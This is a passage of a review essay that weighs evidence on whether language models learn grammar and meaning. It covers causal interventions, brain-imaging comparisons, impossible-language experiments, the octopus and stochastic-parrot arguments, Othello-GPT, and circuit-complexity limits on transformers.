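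Whether language models learn rules based on word order or on sentence structure depends on how they are trained. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. When Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, the models learned the structural rule. The result shows that a general-purpose network can learn structural rules from text, but the sentences were much simpler than real English.

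### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for grammar in a model's internal vectors. In *probing*, they train a small program to predict a grammatical feature from those vectors, such as whether the subject is plural.

Since a model can hold information without using it, as BERT apparently did on HANS, researchers also use *causal interventions*. For example, a researcher could run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and replace the part of its internal state that seems to encode a singular subject with the matching part from a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model then favours "are" over "is", it was using that information to choose the verb.

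A 2025 study that Mahowald co-wrote applied such interventions to sentences like "Which book did she say he read?", where "which book" comes first but is the object of "read". English has several constructions of this kind, including questions and relative clauses, which linguists had long grouped together. The interventions showed that models process some of them with shared mechanisms. Other researchers have found that models use shared representations of grammatical concepts across very different languages.

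Futrell and Mahowald think this means the claim that LLMs rely only on surface patterns can no longer be defended. They also caution that a method that is too flexible can find structure that isn't there, that the structures inside models are sometimes wrong, and that the models don't always generalise as people do. No one is likely to find a neat textbook rule inside a network, but Futrell and Mahowald note that nobody expects to find one in a brain either.

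### Brain scans and who did what to whom

Several studies have found similarities between language models and brains. A 2021 study reported that transformers predicted nearly all of the brain activity that could in principle be predicted as people processed sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of the match to how the data was split and to the similarity between consecutive brain measurements. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* (2026) covers a newer study of people listening to a story, in which later brain responses matched deeper layers of a language model.

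In ordinary stories, sentences with different meanings usually use different words, so a model can match brain activity without representing grammar. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki tried to remove this problem in *When word order matters* (2025). They wrote 108 sentences in six groups, with largely the same words within each group. One group contained both "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read the sentences in a brain scanner.

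Fodor and colleagues then took every pair of sentences i and j and calculated how similar the brain's responses to them were, and how similar a model's representations of them were:

score = correlation between brain similarity(i, j) and model similarity(i, j)

A positive score means that sentences with similar representations in the model tend to produce similar brain activity. As a second standard of comparison, a separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table shows the results for the 918 pairs within groups, where structure matters most.

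| | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformer vectors, average of five models | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Separate word vectors for each role, such as doer and recipient | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the similarity | – | 0.84 |
| People's ratings | About 0 | – |

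The transformers matched the brain better than a model with no word order, but worse than the two models that explicitly record who did what to whom. The transformers' representations of sentences with swapped roles were too similar. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence the way the brain does.

The last row of the table seriously complicates these results, because people's ratings of meaning had almost no correlation with the brain data. A model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have scored about zero, and even the best model tested scored only 0.07. The brain measure evidently captures something other than people's considered judgments of meaning.

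The choice of models matters too. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the five transformers were ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings, which turn text into vectors and are not chatbots. Fodor and colleagues also analysed Llama 3 layer by layer, and most of its layers matched the brain poorly as well. But the best-performing model in the brain comparison relied on GPT-4 to label each word's role, so an LLM had already identified who did what to whom.

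GPT-4's direct ratings matched people's better than anything else did. Asking models directly made them look better than their vectors did, whereas in the dispute about grammaticality it often made them look worse than their probabilities did. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results do not show that transformers fail to represent grammatical structure. The study is evidence that certain vectors are poor models of the brain, but only weak evidence about whether LLMs understand role-swapped sentences.

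A close match between language models and the brain would also not settle whether the models have learned grammar. Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that such similarities can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot identify one, because different mechanisms can produce similar patterns.

### Impossible languages

Some conceivable rules of grammar appear in no known language, such as forming negatives by putting "not" after the third word of every sentence. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition think children cannot acquire rules based on counting words, because the human capacity for language only works with hierarchical structure. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the success of LLMs with English would reveal little about why human languages are as they are.

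In 2024, Julie Kallini and four colleagues tested the claim that language models learn unnatural languages as easily as human ones. They trained models on English and on artificially altered versions of it. The models learned ordinary English faster than any of the altered versions, and the researchers concluded that language models have biases that suit human language.

In their commentary, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell object that only two of the versions were much harder than English. One shuffled the words of each sentence at random, which leaves no word order to learn. The other used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. Several other impossible versions were almost as easy as English. Bowers and Mitchell argue that failures on shuffled text are unsurprising because any learner must do badly on some kinds of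 data. In their view, though, success on even some impossible languages rules out LLMs as models of human learning. Like Bolhuis and colleagues, they also cite studies in which models learned reversed text about as well as normal text.

Both descriptions of the 2024 results can be true, because every altered version was harder to learn, but some only slightly. This counts against the claim that models learn the altered and original versions equally easily. But a slight difference in difficulty would hardly explain why no human language uses such rules.

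Reversed text may not be the best test of the Chomskyan claim. Reversing a sentence keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, so phrases stay together. Futrell and Mahowald think one of language models' main biases is towards *information locality*, which means the models learn more easily when words that help predict each other are close together. A learner with that bias should find reversed English fairly easy. Rules that depend on counting words are a better test.

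It is also unclear whether people would pass the same test. Bolhuis and colleagues cite a 2003 brain-imaging study in which a language area of the brain responded to real rules in a way it did not respond to invented rules that no human language could have. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers in that study learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. They may have learned the impossible version through general problem-solving instead of their capacity for language, but if so, learning speed alone cannot show which languages are humanly possible.

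Futrell and Mahowald say that a model can be informative even if it isn't limited to learning human languages. They prefer to ask which altered languages are hard for models and why. This question is more useful, but answering it doesn't provide a simple test of whether LLMs learn as people do.

### Do language models explain human language?

Children hear a limited number of sentences, and many grammars would fit them. Chomsky proposed that children are born with a *universal grammar* that rules out most of those grammars. His theory was attractive because it would explain both how children learn quickly and why languages resemble each other.

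Futrell and Mahowald think neural networks have weakened this reasoning. Every learner needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Large networks can represent a vast range of patterns, and could even memorise their training data, but they still tend to learn simple generalisations that work on new data. Researchers used to assume that a good learner had to be unable to consider most of the wrong answers, but a soft preference can sometimes replace that hard restriction. Children may still have innate restrictions, but that claim now needs separate evidence. Models learn from much more language than children do, so children may need stronger biases than the models have.

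Borchmann goes further and sees LLMs as vindicating the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that language is everything people say and write, organised mainly by frequency. Mańczak also held that a theory of language should be able to produce language, just as a chemist confirms what water is made of by combining hydrogen and oxygen. LLMs pass this test, which Chomsky's theories never did. But a system that produces language doesn't prove that people produce it the same way. Frequency alone also explains too little, since the models trained by Ahuja and colleagues preferred an arrangement that never appeared in their training text.

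Children don't simply follow frequency either. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues cite a study that compared Finnish and Polish children with a computational model. The model learned verb forms for "you", which are very common in what children hear, before the forms for "I". The children used the "I" forms earlier and more accurately. They presumably had more reason to talk about themselves, and a model that only looks for patterns in text has no such reason.

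Popescu-Belis concludes that LLMs are for now a poor model of human language. Children learn through constant interaction, and little in a transformer resembles a brain apart from simplified neurons and their connections. Popescu-Belis adds that as models get better at imitating people, their creators seem to understand less about how this is possible. Lupyan is more optimistic, because any aspect of grammar needed to use language should turn up in a system that uses it well, and researchers could look for it there. But they could miss something necessary if the model represents it in an unfamiliar form, or find features that only machines need.

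Philip Resnik illustrates this concern with a thought experiment in which aliens learn to produce human language by reading everything ever written, and scientists can examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect those brains to use the same mechanisms as ours. He also notes that sharks and dolphins both hunt, but sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists studying dolphins would still learn a lot from sharks, such as what hunting does and doesn't require. They also expect more convergence than Resnik does, because a problem with many competing demands may have few good solutions. Artificial vision networks did develop stages resembling those in primate brains, but whether the same happens with language is unsettled.

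Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, object to much of the testing itself. Linguists distinguish *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it, and they use grammaticality judgments to study human competence. But a model's correct judgment need not come from human-like knowledge, just as airplanes and birds fly by different means. Callegari and Simonsen would use language tests to measure what LLMs do, without drawing conclusions about their competence.

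This caution applies to failures as much as to successes, so it weakens both Dentella and colleagues' conclusions and Hu and colleagues'. But it seems too strong as a general ban. Linguists also infer human competence from behaviour, and with models they can check the inference by controlling the training text and changing the internal state. If a model applies subject–verb agreement to sentences it could not have copied, and changing its representation of the subject changes the verb, it is reasonable to say that it has learned the rule, though not necessarily in the way a child does.

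*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests using models to test linguistic hypotheses, provided that the models learn under plausible conditions and researchers test them carefully. This is probably their most valuable role in linguistics. Researchers can easily train a small model without ever showing it a certain kind of sentence, which nobody could do with a child. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that the electricity to train one costs about 36 cents. Such an experiment can show that a rule is learnable without those sentences, which refutes any claim that the rule must be innate because no learner could acquire it without them. Researchers still have to study children to find out how they acquire the rule.

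## Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Some critics argue that no test result could show that an LLM understands language, because LLMs learn from text, and text contains only the form of language, not its meaning. On this view, a model that learned grammar or how to translate would just have learned more form.

This argument has several versions. The table lists the six premises they draw on, with the main reply to each. No author relies on all of them.

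| | Premise | Main reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Following rules about symbols cannot produce understanding, however good the answers are | The system as a whole may understand even if no part of it does |
| 2 | Words have meaning through a connection to something outside language | Relations between concepts supply much of their meaning, and speakers can inherit reference from their community |
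| 3 | Text does not contain enough information to learn that connection | Text describes the world, and a model can reconstruct part of what it describes |
| 4 | Speakers leave out what everyone knows, so text cannot teach it | Other texts often state what one text leaves out |
| 5 | No communicative intent or model of the world lies behind an LLM's output | Experiments have found internal models of a described world in some systems |
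| 6 | LLMs learn from text alone | Leading systems also learn from images, sound, running code and feedback |

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese, alone in a room with rule books. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols, follows the rules and passes back answers. The room seems to them to understand Chinese, but the person in it doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, because a computer also just follows rules about symbols.

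The usual reply is that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rules and books might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the books and would still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply think the memorised rules could amount to an understanding the person cannot access. Both sides are relying on intuition, and no experiment could settle the matter because Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect. His argument applies to any symbols, not only text. A camera gives a program more symbols, so if Searle is right, adding one would not help.

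In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a learner whose situation is close to how LLMs learn. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads to more symbols they cannot read. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*. He proposed connecting a basic stock of words to perception and building the others from them. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. So even on Harnad's view, a learner could get much of its vocabulary from text once some words were connected to the world.

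### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend *conceptual role theory*, the view that a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts. They deny that most words get their meaning from a connection to things. For example, a country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, make them too small to see or larger than a house, or track them entirely online. These would have no appearance in common, but they would all be stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people affixing stamps to letters for delivery has already learned part of what "postage stamp" means.

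There is some evidence that models learn such relations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that even simple word vectors correlate with people's ratings of how concepts relate. It also points out that conceptual role theory traditionally requires a speaker to draw the right inferences, which takes more than association. For example, a model could place "hot" near "cold" without learning that the same soup cannot be both.

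Other critics think that inference isn't enough either. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories based on inference need some interaction with the world. Saying "this is a cat" links the word to perception, and hearing it can lead to action. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the theory even for its easiest case, the word "and", which logicians define by two rules:

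- From A and B separately, infer "A and B".
- From "A and B", infer A, and infer B.

An LLM that reliably followed these rules would know everything the definition requires. Anyone who still says its "and" is meaningless needs to add a condition, such as an intention to say something. Conceptual role therefore seems a good account of "and" and a reasonable one of "postage stamp". It is much less convincing for "red", since someone could know how "red" relates to every other colour word yet be unable to pick out a red apple.

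People can also refer to things they have never encountered. Everyone alive today knows Aristotle only through what others have said and written. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because other English speakers knew the difference. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls this the prevailing view of reference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the view to language models. A model's training text comes from people who used "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle, so the model's use of the name might refer to him too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes this argument among the main replies to sceptics.

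The reply is a good answer to the claim that reference requires perceiving the thing referred to. But in Saul Kripke's version of the theory, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. An LLM can meet this condition only if it has intentions, which is a separate dispute.

### The octopus

The best-known argument that text contains too little information comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

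M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents speakers can use them to convey. In their account, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Text records only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B's attempt to build one went. The octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote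 that. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict an observable failure, and their prediction has held up poorly for written answers. Current LLMs readily give sensible advice about bears and catapults. A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* points out that Bender and Koller also thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals".

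In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that learns language only by intercepting messages between two people. They consider the objection that more text might be enough for it to learn meaning, but reply that people constantly want to say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But a learner can generalise instead. People don't memorise every possible sum to add, and a system that has learned how ropes, levers and weights relate to each other can say something useful about a new catapult.

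A better defence is that LLMs do not learn from pure form. Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from labelled data, such as sentence pairs marked "implied". They also concede that the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, includes tests that specify what output a program should give for a certain input. They call this partial grounding. This is a large concession, because ordinary text is full of similar material, such as questions with answers, instructions followed by reports of what happened, and misunderstandings that somebody corrects. If all of this counts as grounding, the argument may be sound but has little bearing on LLMs. If it doesn't, systems trained mostly on form have done what Bender and Koller argued they could not.

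Bender and Koller also named a result that would seem to contradict their argument. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to connect them. If these became as accurate as ordinary systems, Bender and Koller wrote, they could save their argument by accepting that accurate translation does not require understanding. LLMs translate very well, but they can't settle the question because their training text includes many translations.

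Part of the argument survives. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and a model that has received only text cannot answer "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" These examples show a real limit on connecting words to what someone sees, but not on holding a conversation.

Bender and Koller support their case with evidence about children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't show what a system with thousands of times more text can do. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer, still comes up in these debates (The Straits Times, *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, 2026). She is a weak example for supporters of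 text-only learning because she did not learn from language alone. She connected the word "water" to a thing when she felt water running over her hand.

### A proof about learning from assertions

William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith gave the question a mathematical form in 2021, in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. In their model, an expression e has a value ⟦e | c⟧ in a context c. The learner never sees the values. It can only ask whether two expressions have the same value in a context:

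A(e, e′ | c) = 1 if ⟦e | c⟧ = ⟦e′ | c⟧, and 0 otherwise

The answers stand in for assertions in text, such as a line of code stating that x must equal 5. The learner has to represent each expression so that a fixed procedure can use the representations to tell, without asking anything more, whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

A system can learn meaning from text alone if every expression has the same value in every context, as "2 + 3" does. To represent an expression, the system goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and picks the first one with the same value. Expressions with equal values therefore get the same representation. The search always ends because the list includes the original expression.

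If an expression's value can change with context, there are classes of languages for which no method works. Suppose an expression e is true when a number n in its context is below some threshold, and false otherwise. The languages differ only in the threshold, and one has no threshold, so e is always true in it. The learner can ask only finitely many questions before it settles on a representation, so some language has a threshold higher than every n it asked about. The learner will represent e identically in that language and in the one without a threshold, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

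The second result seems to count against LLMs, since natural language depends heavily on context, as words like "I" and "here" show, but it uses a very strict standard of success. The learner must be right about every expression in every context, and a single method has to work for the whole class of languages. An LLM that interprets nearly all ordinary sentences correctly does not contradict the proof. The model also makes learning easier in one way, because the learner gets a truthful answer to any question it asks, whereas real texts contain mistakes and lies. In the threshold example, a learner who could observe directly whether e was true would do no better, since it could also check only finitely many values of n. The example therefore gives no reason to think perception would succeed where text fails.

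### What speakers leave unsaid

In The Gradient's *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (2021), the computer scientist Walid Saba argues that machine learning is not even relevant to understanding. The central argument has four steps:

1. Speakers leave out whatever they can assume that listeners know, so ordinary language is highly compressed.
2. To understand an utterance, a listener has to restore the missing information.
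3. Machine learning compresses data, by finding a single function that covers many cases.
4. Compressing is the opposite of restoring, so machine learning cannot produce understanding.

Few linguists would deny that speakers leave out common knowledge, but the last step of the argument is mistaken. A system can compress its training data into general knowledge and later use that knowledge to expand a short message. For example, it could learn a rule about containers from thousands of sentences, then use it to work out why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase.

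Saba also uses the trophy sentence to argue that statistics cannot determine what "it" refers to, because "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts about equally often. Saba estimates that a system would need to see about 40 million variations of the sentence, because such a system would have no general category that includes both suitcases and briefcases. But neural networks represent similar words similarly, and language models had already beaten the Winograd schemas in 2019, though partly through word association. FrameBench, the test of unstated background, provides better evidence, because the strongest models made almost no errors on it in English. This result contradicts the claim that machine learning cannot recover what speakers leave out, but it does not show that text is sufficient, because those models had more than plain text to learn from.

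Text can supply much of this knowledge because a fact that one writer omits may appear in a manual, a children's book or a question on a forum. But a few facts are so obvious that hardly anyone states them. Most dogs have four legs, to use Bender and Koller's example, but writers have little reason to say so, and the frequency of words can misrepresent the frequency of things. Pi and colleagues describe a similar gap when they attribute models' errors about transparent bags to the models never having seen one.

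Saba's third argument is about phrases that refer to the same thing but aren't interchangeable. Mary can teach her brother that 7 + 9 = 16 without teaching him that 7 + 9 = √256. Saba holds that neural networks represent only the value of an expression and so must miss such differences. This is wrong about LLMs, which normally give "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" different vectors.

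Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, shows an LLM making the mistake about √256. The LLM also took "the loud omelet" literally, although the phrase meant the customer eating one. These examples record errors from 2024 and cannot show a permanent limit. They also lack a human baseline, and some of the answers counted as correct are doubtful. For example, Saba marks the LLM wrong for taking "brilliant" in "a brilliant acquisition" to describe the acquisition, as many English speakers would.

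### A board the model never saw

A system trained only on sequences of symbols might learn only which symbols tend to follow which. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "F5, D6, C3". For training data, they used 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random. They did not give the model the rules or a picture of the board.

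Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened with one particular move of the four possible. The moves it predicted in those games were still almost always legal.

They then used probing to read the board from the model's internal vectors. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

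In the main experiment, a causal intervention, Li and colleagues changed the internal vectors until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If Othello-GPT was using this representation to choose moves, its predictions should fit the altered board, even though the list of moves was the same. They did, with about 0.1 errors per altered board, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which the model could not have seen in training.

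The Othello result refutes the general claim that prediction can only teach surface patterns. It doesn't show that LLMs have an accurate model of the whole world, which is much more complicated than an Othello board. A list of moves also determines the board completely, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes and is sometimes false.

In a 2024 experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these turns implied, it contained many streets that don't exist. The models also did badly when they had to take detours. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence of a correct internal model, and researchers have to look for such a model directly.

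A similar experiment bears on Bender and Koller's claim that a model cannot learn what programs do from code alone. Researchers trained a small transformer on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The model developed a representation of what the programs did, and altering that representation changed the output as expected. However, each training program came with examples of its inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller would count as partial grounding.

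### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the risks of large models, such as their environmental impact and biased training data, but it is best known for the phrase in its title. A stochastic (random) parrot is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, with no reference to meaning. The paper also says that a language model's text is not based on communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

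People now use "stochastic parrot" for many different claims, and *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* separates seven of them. One is that LLMs are *Markov chains*, which choose each word using only the few words before it. The post regards this claim as refuted. Technically, an LLM that reads a fixed maximum number of tokens is a Markov chain with an enormous number of possible states. But the label is misleading because it suggests that the model looks up probabilities in a table of word counts, when it computes them from internal representations.

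Othello-GPT is evidence against a blanket denial that a language model's text draws on a model of the world. The claim that the text draws on no model of the reader is also hard to maintain after post-training. The writer and artist Salvaggio (2026), who respects Bender and colleagues' paper, finds this the hardest of its three claims to accept, because a whole industry now adjusts models to suit an imagined reader. Bender and colleagues argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio replies that much of the web consists of people doing that, although the text preserves only their wording and not their intent.

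The claim about communicative intent has held up better. Salvaggio writes to tell readers something, whereas a model writes because somebody prompted it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot too, and others in AI have argued seriously that humans also repeat what they hear. Bender answers in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people reuse phrases "because they're meaningful to us". This fairly describes the difference as people experience it, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a phrase is being reused meaningfully.

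Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell, published a clarification in 2026 called "No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, Mitchell distinguishes language models from AI systems, which do not count as stochastic parrots. Limiting the claim to language models makes it easier to defend but less informative about the products people use, since a chatbot that searches the web and runs code is an AI system in this sense.

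### Learning from images, sound, code and feedback

Keller and Eisenmann explain that LLMs that handle images, audio or video first turn them into tokens. Training on this material provides something that plain text lacks, as does post-training.

| Training material | What it adds | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images and sound paired with text | Which sights and sounds a word applies to | Touch, taste and smell |
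| Results of running code | What a program does | Anything outside the computer |
| People's ratings of answers | Whether readers liked an answer | Why they liked it, and whether it was true |
| Feedback on actions | Whether an instruction had the intended effect | Situations unlike those in training |

The change is most complete for programming languages. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A system that runs programs during training observes that function directly, so their argument no longer applies to such a system.

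Bender and Koller accept that a learner could acquire meaning in natural language to the extent that its data reflects communicative intent. They call training on photos and on records of successful conversations an exciting research direction. A model that has learned from captioned photos can connect "dog" to dogs in new pictures, which the octopus in their thought experiment could not do because it had only text. It is much less clear how much images improve the understanding of ordinary text, since the gains on FrameBench may have other causes.

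Salvaggio doubts that new inputs change anything fundamental. A chatbot can look up whether a train has left, but the answer arrives as more text, and the model responds to it as it would to any prompt. Searle would make the same objection to camera input. But people also see the train only through nerve signals, which are informative because they depend on where the train is. A live timetable depends on that too, though much less richly than sight does. If this dependence is enough for grounding, a model with current data has some. Otherwise, sceptics need to explain what human nerve signals have that the model's input lacks.

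### Different kinds of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute suggest that understanding may come in more than one form. They describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are compact mental models of how things cause each other. People can build these models from little data and use them to imagine what would have happened if something had been different. The history of astronomy shows the preference for such models, as Ptolemy's many circles gave way to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short account of gravity.

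LLMs learn statistical correlations on a scale that people cannot match. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it still makes sense to call these correlations "spurious" if they give LLMs the same abilities as people. They suggest that this could be a new form of understanding, and compare it to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins with what some call an alien intuition.

This view is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict because it leads researchers to ask what each kind of system can do and where it fails. But "a different kind of understanding" could become an excuse for any failure, so anyone who claims that a system understands should specify which new cases it will get right.

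The contrast has become less sharp since 2022. Mitchell and Krakauer expected statistical models to be better at problems that need huge amounts of stored knowledge, and people to be better where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. Models have since reached expert level in contest and research mathematics, where stored knowledge alone is not enough. Othello-GPT also shows that a system can build a compact model by learning correlations.

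### Reference, intent and experience

Critics who say that LLMs don't understand may mean that the models' words refer to nothing, that the models have no intent to communicate, or that they have never experienced what they write about. These claims are largely independent. A camera could help a system connect "dog" to dogs without giving it any intent to communicate. A person with no sense of smell can refer to the smell of coffee and ask somebody about it.

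Mitchell and Krakauer use the word "tickle" to illustrate the claim about experience. People know what it means for a tickle to make them laugh because they have bodies, while an LLM can only connect the word to other words. If understanding "tickle" requires the sensation, text cannot provide it, and probably nothing else in current training can either. But people talk competently about many sensations they have never had. For example, a translator who has never given birth can accurately translate a description of labour pains.

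*Large Models of What?* (2024) combines the claims about intent and experience into a broader objection. It takes an *enactive* view, on which language is something people with bodies do together, and warns that calling LLM output "language understanding" gradually changes what the phrase means. Some philosophers add that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* accepts that engineering progress cannot refute this argument, but says the argument concerns the social status of LLMs, not their abilities. That seems right, and it matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot's promise, since a person or company has to answer for it.

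Separating what a system has from what it must work out about the speaker helps show which of these disputes matter for NLP.

| | What the system itself might have | What it has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Words that stand for things | Which thing the speaker means |
| Communicative intent | Something it wants to convey | What the speaker wants to convey |
| Experience | Sensations and feelings | What the speaker's description of a sensation implies |

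Task performance and reliability depend only on the right-hand column. If a customer asks a company to cancel "the second order", the system has to find the right order, and the customer will notice if it doesn't. It makes no difference to the customer whether the word "order" refers to anything when the system uses it. Similarly, a system that guesses at an ambiguous request fails to establish what the speaker wants, and it could stop guessing without having wishes of its own.

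The claim about reference bears most directly on whether NLP is solved, provided that reference means the practical ability to connect words to the right things. Text-only training limits this ability because some requests concern what is in front of the speaker, and tests can measure the resulting errors. The ability to recognise communicative intent in others, which is how Bender and Koller define understanding, matters in the same way. A system's own intentions and experiences matter for whether it understands as a person does, but solving NLP would require them only if the goal were to build another speaker, and most of the field has had a more modest aim.

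## What can a transformer not compute?

Some limits of transformers are mathematical, so training on more text cannot remove them. The best known concerns long series of steps in which each step depends on the one before. If a widely believed conjecture is true, a transformer that must answer immediately cannot track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps. It can if it first writes out the intermediate steps, as reasoning models do.

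### A fixed number of steps per token

An LLM produces each token by passing vectors through a fixed stack of layers, such as the 126 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The layers run one after another because each needs the results of the layer below, but within a layer the model processes all positions at the same time. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers. A recurrent network, by contrast, takes another sequential step for every word it reads.

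Transformers are quick to train because they process data in parallel. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal suggest that this parallelism limits what transformers can compute, and that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

Researchers state such limits precisely by comparing transformers with *circuits*, which are networks of simple gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that circuits suit transformers better than Chomsky's classification of grammars does, because a transformer computes in parallel to a fixed depth instead of applying rules to symbols one after another.

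The class of problems that matters most here is TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and *majority*, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1 and makes counting easy.

### The main theorems and their assumptions

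Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) studied problems such as *parity*, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the answer. But ordinary attention takes a weighted average, and Hahn proved that one symbol's influence on the output shrinks as the string gets longer, so the model's confidence in its answer falls towards 50%. He also proved that no simplified transformer in which each position attends to only one other can solve parity at all lengths.

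Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then built a transformer that solves parity with perfect accuracy. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the vectors, can amplify the small differences and make the model as confident as desired. Hahn's result is still correct, but it concerns how confidently certain transformers can answer.

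Merrill and Sabharwal proved a more general limit. A circuit of majority gates can simulate any transformer with L layers, and its depth is at most

3 + (9 + 2a)L

Here a is the constant depth of a circuit that adds a list of numbers. The input length n does not appear, so everything the transformer computes in one pass is in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the model stores each number with at most c log n bits, for some constant c. This is generous, since log₂ n is about 20 for a million-token input, and developers often run models with 16 bits or fewer. The follow-up *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that first-order logic, extended with a way to say "for most positions", can describe everything such a transformer computes.

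The theorem does not show that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰, and according to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers cannot.

Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou looked at a more familiar kind of problem in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). Suppose a text lists n people with their mothers, and then n mothers with their birthplaces. To say where Ana's mother was born, a system has to look up the mother and then look up her birthplace. A single layer cannot do this correctly in every case if

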